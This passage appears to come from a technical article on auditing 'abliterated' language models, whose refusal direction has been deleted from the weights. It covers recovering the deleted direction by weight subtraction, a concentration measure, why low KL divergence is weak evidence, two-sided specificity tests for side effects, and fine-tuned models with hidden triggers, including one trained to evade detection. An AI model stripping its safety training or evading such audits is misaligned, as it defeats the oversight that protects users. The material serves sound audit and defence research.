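The odd self-description that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 is a third kind of error. They gave the original and edited versions of Llama 3 8B a list of five requests and asked which ones the model should accept. Both versions accepted the requests for a detective story and a list of tourist attractions in Paris, and said they would reject those for explicit erotica, instructions for a petrol bomb and a racist manifesto.

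The original model described its own behavior accurately. The edited model answers most harmful requests, so its description was probably wrong, and its reasons made little sense. It said it would reject the petrol-bomb request because the request was a factual question and not "a request for a creative response".

This is likely because the model learned during post-training how to describe its behaviour, and the edit changed the behaviour without training the model to describe the change. The example also counts against the idea that the edit makes a model agree to everything, since the model still picked out the three requests its developer would want it to reject. But this is one answer from one model, and nobody has measured how often abliterated models describe themselves this way.

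Self-description, injected concepts and planted text have little to do with harmful requests, so changes in any of them are off-target effects. The effect on detecting injected concepts is the best supported. It appears in several models, remains after comparison with a random-direction control of similar size, and resembles the effect of a very different intervention. The effect on planted text is large, but much of it may be due to the changed answers and to whatever caused the unexplained results of the random deletions.

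### Reports and experiences

These results don't settle whether models have experiences. In the injection test, researchers can check the model's report because they know they added a vector for "bread", but they have no such check for a claim to feel sad. A correct report shows that the answer depends on the activations, which could be true of a system with no experiences. The researchers who edited Gemma warn against reading their results as evidence of consciousness, and Lindsey leaves the question open.

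*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that suppressing certain internal features sharply increased models' claims of experience, while amplifying those features reduced the claims. Even if training taught models to deny inner states, removing the denial does not necessarily make their answers more truthful, because they also learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

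*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments that changed models' claims about consciousness by removing the refusal direction or adding a "consciousness" direction. The added direction came from the difference between answers that affirmed consciousness and answers that denied it, so it may represent only a tendency to give affirming answers. The same objection applies to the preference training on Gemma and the other models if anyone takes its results as evidence of experience.

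A lack of reports is equally inconclusive. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models do not report injected pain states. The models may have nothing to report, may be unable to detect this kind of injection, or may have learned in training not to mention it.

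## What an audit of the edit can establish

Suppose an auditor has the weights of an original model and an edited copy, and the copy's publisher says the edit removed one refusal direction. The auditor can check most of that claim by subtracting one set of weights from the other, without running either model. Experiments are needed to check whether the direction is related to refusal and whether anything else depends on it.

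### Recovering the direction by subtraction

Weight orthogonalization subtracts r(rᵀW) from each matrix W that it edits, so the weight difference is

ΔW = W − W' = r(rᵀW).

Every column of ΔW is a multiple of r. Take r = (0.6, 0.8) again, and a matrix whose columns are (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their projections on r are 0.6 and 2, so the edit turns the columns into (0.64, −0.48) and (0.8, −0.6). The columns of ΔW are then (0.36, 0.48) and (1.2, 1.6), and dividing either by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). The auditor has recovered r without using any prompts, except for its sign, which doesn't matter because deleting r and deleting −r are the same edit.

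For a large matrix, singular value decomposition does the same job. It splits ΔW into a sum of rank-1 pieces with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measures how much of the change lies in the largest piece:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

For an abliterated Qwen3 model, E₁ was 1.0 on average over the output matrices in the middle third of the layers. With r in hand, the auditor can check each part of the publisher's description:

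| Claim | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Only certain matrices changed | ΔW is zero for all the others |
| Each change removes one direction | E₁ is 1, apart from rounding |
| It is the same direction throughout | Directions from different matrices have a cosine of 1 or −1 |
| The deletion is complete | rᵀW' is zero (at strength w, it is (1 − w)rᵀW) |
| Nothing else in the weights changed | Repeating the edit on the original reproduces the published weights |

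The last check is the most valuable because it would expose any undisclosed training after the deletion. It covers only the weights, so the auditor has to compare the chat template and settings separately. Fafuła did this by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for every file in all four downloads.

Compression makes these checks less exact. If rounding to 4 bits changes a matrix three times as much as the deletion does, E₁ falls to about 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, even for a perfect single-direction edit. The auditor may still be able to find r among the scattered rounding errors, but those errors could also mask other small changes.

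The auditor also needs the right original model to compare against. When Hurtado compared the abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained version instead of the chat version, E₁ fell to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit. Using an already abliterated relative as the "original" hid the edit in both models tested. An auditor should get the original from its developer, preferably with a signed hash, not from whoever published the edited copy.

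Comparing models' internals can also distinguish edits that share a name. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) examined abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which complied with 93% and 100% of 20 harmful requests, respectively. Messenger computed the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in each model before and after the edit. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. The edited Gemma model's publisher had explained that they used a modified recipe because ordinary orthogonalization gave different results on that design.

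### What the weight difference leaves open

An edit can have exactly the right form and no effect on refusal. When Hurtado deleted a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, E₁ was again 1.0, but an automatic classifier found no unsafe answers to harmful prompts. When Hurtado deleted the refusal direction itself, the classifier rated 75% of the answers unsafe. Hurtado also trained an abliterated model to refuse again. Its refusal rate was 100%, compared with 12% without this training, but E₁ was still 1.0.

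Ordinary changes to a model can also score highly. Hurtado tested the measure on 57 uncensored models and 37 models that people had fine-tuned or merged for other purposes. A cut-off of 0.5 for E₁ caught 90% of the uncensored models but also flagged 22% of the others. Running the model helps even to establish that an edit removed refusal. Combining E₁ with a measurement of activations along the refusal direction caught 93% of the uncensored models and reduced false alarms to 14%.

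An auditor can use the weights to list components that the deletion might affect. The length of rᵀW measures how strongly each block can write along r, and the auditor can calculate which components read along directions that overlap with r. But the weights alone don't give r·x, and they don't include labels such as "moral judgement" or "caution about medicines" for the components. A small overlap doesn't rule out a side effect either, as the moral judgement result in Llama 3.1 showed.

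The auditor can confirm that r controls refusal by running the original model with r deleted and with r added, but cannot determine from these runs what r represents or which other behaviours depend on it.

### Why a low KL divergence is weak evidence

Some editing programs search for an edit with a low KL divergence on harmless prompts, so a published model may come with a low figure as evidence that the edit changed little else. A high figure is informative, but an edit can cause two kinds of change that leave the figure low.

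Answers that the model was nearly undecided about can flip at very little cost. Suppose the original gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, and the edit swaps them. The divergence is

0.55 log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02.

A model that always picks the likelier word now gives the opposite answer, at a KL divergence only a fifth of the usual limit of 0.1. The limit would allow the probability of "yes" to drop from 0.55 to 0.34 on every prompt, since the KL divergence would be about 0.09. A model is most likely to be this close to undecided when it makes judgements under uncertainty.

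The average can also hide large changes on a few prompts. If 5% of prompts have a divergence of 1.0 and the rest have 0.04, the average is

0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088,

which passes. A divergence of 1.0 is a drastic change, enough to take a two-way answer from 90% "yes" to about 24%.

The test prompts may not include the affected situations. The 2024 filter used 32 harmless prompts. If a situation makes up 5% of ordinary use, a random sample of 32 prompts has a 19% chance of missing it, and at 1% the chance is 72%. The real chance of missing a sensitive question was probably higher, because Arditi and colleagues had excluded borderline requests.

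Many checks also cover only the first token of the answer. In the share-forecasting study, each forecast was a block of structured data that opened the same way whether the model predicted a rise or a fall. A first-token check on those prompts would have found almost no divergence, despite the extra predictions of a rise. In the tests by Siu and colleagues, the edits that worsened social behaviour had passed a first-token check.

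A high KL divergence can be harmless. If a model used to begin 90% of its answers with "Sure" and 10% with "Certainly", and the edit reverses those proportions, the divergence is about 1.76, but users would not care about the change. KL divergence is more useful if the auditor measures it over whole answers, reports the largest values as well as the average, and reads the answers that produced those values.

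### Testing both sides of a behaviour

A specificity test checks whether an edit changes only its target by also measuring similar behaviour that the edit should leave alone. For example, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a steering vector that makes a model less likely to flatter users also makes it less likely to agree with users who are right.

Buchan wrote two opposing statements on each of 25 topics, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round", or "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. In each trial, the user stated one of these opinions and asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 whether it agreed. The test for sycophancy was whether the model agreed with both sides of a topic, because agreeing with only one could reflect its own opinion. Llama was sycophantic on seven topics, where it agreed with an average of 93% of statements.

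The steering vector was the average activation when the model disagreed minus the average when it agreed. Adding it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements on settled scientific questions by 20%. For the correct statements that the model had originally accepted about as often as the sycophantic ones, the reduction was 14%. The vector therefore worked partly by making the model disagree more in general.

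Testing only the false statements would have missed this. Llama agreed with fewer than 6% of them before steering, so steering could barely lower that rate. In a partial control with a random direction, the drops in sycophantic and factual agreement differed by only 7.3 percentage points, compared with 74.6 for the real vector.

The size of the measured side effect also depended on the prompt's wording. The main test told the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. At half the steering strength, agreement with correct statements fell by only 3% with this wording, but it fell from 100% to 70% when Buchan asked the same questions neutrally. An auditor who tried only one wording could have badly underestimated the side effect.

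The study covers steering rather than deletion, and its main results come from one model. Buchan suggests that refusal may have a more specific direction than sycophancy does, citing the 2024 experiments. But those experiments did not include a two-sided test, so they can't establish whether this is true.

For refusal, such a test would compare refusals that the edit should remove with objections that it should preserve. An edited model may answer a request for malware, but it should still say that it can't process a recording, that a question rests on a false assumption, or that a plan is dangerous. Each type of objection needs matching cases where no objection is warranted. For example, the auditor could ask whether various pairs of medicines are safe to take together, using equal numbers of safe and unsafe pairs.

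Suppose the original model correctly judges 80% of safe pairs and 80% of unsafe pairs, while the edited model correctly judges about 95% of the safe pairs and 65% of the unsafe ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 80% for both models, so an ordinary benchmark would show no change. But the edited model misses 35% of the unsafe pairs instead of 20%.

### A fuller audit

Before running any tests, the auditor should write down what would count as a side effect. Fafuła registered three predictions, including that the edited models would make more upward calls, which they did. Fafuła also expected them to give fewer forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.45 or below, but such forecasts made up at most 0.2% of any model's output. With a cut-off of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, the edited Gemma gave more low-confidence forecasts than the original (30% compared with 16%).

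The remaining prediction was that the edited models would express less doubt, but Fafuła fixed the list of words to count only after the run. The edited Gemma uses fewer words of doubt than the unedited model, but more if words such as "although" also count. An auditor who fixes the threshold and word list before the run cannot later choose whichever version supports the expected conclusion.

The main tests should use tasks that the original model doesn't refuse, because these would reveal shifts in judgement like the extra upward calls. To choose the tasks, the auditor can measure r·x in the original model, where r is the recovered direction. The auditor can then compare harmless prompts where the deletion removes a lot, perhaps questions about medicine or computer security, with prompts where it removes little. A side effect that comes directly from the deletion should usually be larger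 on the first set.

Deleting random directions would show which changes almost any edit produces. The auditor should match the size of these control edits to the real one, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did, and also test directions computed from unrelated pairs of prompts. Running the original weights through the same software without the deletion would reveal conversion errors.

Testing several models would show whether an effect is general to abliteration or specific to one model. Siu and colleagues found that social behaviour was the most sensitive to refusal suppression in Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 7 billion weights, so testing a small model, which takes less compute, may be a useful guide to larger models in the same family. Their findings on moral judgement show that results carry over less well between families.

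Testing more models also helps when one of them has no room to change. Fafuła let the models choose how far ahead to forecast. The original Qwen chose one week about 95% of the time and the edited version about 55%, the largest shift in the study. Both Gemma models chose one week almost every time, so testing Gemma alone would not have shown that an edit could affect this choice.

Self-report tests would detect changes in how a model describes its own behaviour, limits and internal states. The auditor should ask the model questions with checkable answers, such as whether it will carry out a particular request, and then make the request to see whether the answer was correct.

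All these tests check for effects that someone thought of in advance. To find other effects, the auditor can have both models write freely on many prompts and ask judges to describe the differences without telling them which model is which. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two automatic methods for describing such differences. Both found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini. But both missed the trained behavior of a Gemma model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. They reported only that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken, which were side effects of the training.

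Finished answers can hide a narrow change. A more sensitive test compares the scores that the original and edited models give to every possible next token. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), these scores can show what fine-tuning changed even on text unrelated to the changed behaviour. Any difference found this way is a hypothesis, so the auditor should test it on fresh prompts before reporting it as a side effect.

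### Whether fine-tuning is harder to audit

An edit with side effects may still be easier to audit than the alternatives. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, but one vector can rarely describe the resulting change in weights completely. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 largest directions of change from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions to interpret in a 32-layer model.

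These directions can still be very informative. By monitoring activations along them, Zhong and Raghunathan detected 93% to 100% of uses of a hidden trigger phrase that switched off a model's safety training. They also found unexpected specialities in commercial models, including writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But for models trained to forget a topic, the method detected 36% to 95% of questions about that topic, depending on the model. An auditor who has explained some of the directions can't be sure that the rest are unimportant.

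Checks based only on activations can also fail to detect fine-tuning. Messenger examined an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 that complied with 97% of harmful requests. Harmful and harmless prompts were about as far apart in its activations as in the original model's (5.45 standard deviations, compared with 5.67), and the direction separating them was largely intact. The fine-tune's training procedure is not public, so Messenger could only suggest explanations.

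A single-direction deletion that passes the reproduction check has advantages over this. The original weights and a few thousand numbers determine the whole edit, which leaves very little room for a hidden trigger. The auditor can apply half the deletion and see whether a side effect shrinks, or replace r with a control vector and leave everything else the same. Two downloads with the same original weights, direction, edited matrices and number format are the same model, so one thorough set of tests can cover both.

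The advantage is smaller for the multi-vector, tuned or healed edits that people also call abliteration, especially if their publishers don't describe them. A fine-tuned model with public training data and extensive tests may be better understood than a simple deletion that nobody has tested.

Fine-tuning may also be easier to interpret than the number of directions suggests. Hurtado fine-tuned six Qwen models and found that E₁ stayed high even as they became uncensored, so a single direction dominated much of the change. Methods for interpreting fine-tuned models are also improving. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to find features that differ between a model and its fine-tuned version. The network isolated features that caused the trained behaviour in ten test models, whereas earlier versions of the technique had struggled with narrow fine-tuning.

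Checking a disclosed edit is also much easier than detecting an undisclosed one. Hurtado trained a small Qwen model to evade both detection measures. Its E₁ was only 0.29 and it kept nearly all of its general knowledge, but it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. A platform using those measures to screen for uncensored models would have let it through. But if its publisher had described it as a single-direction deletion, the auditor could have disproved that by subtracting the weights.
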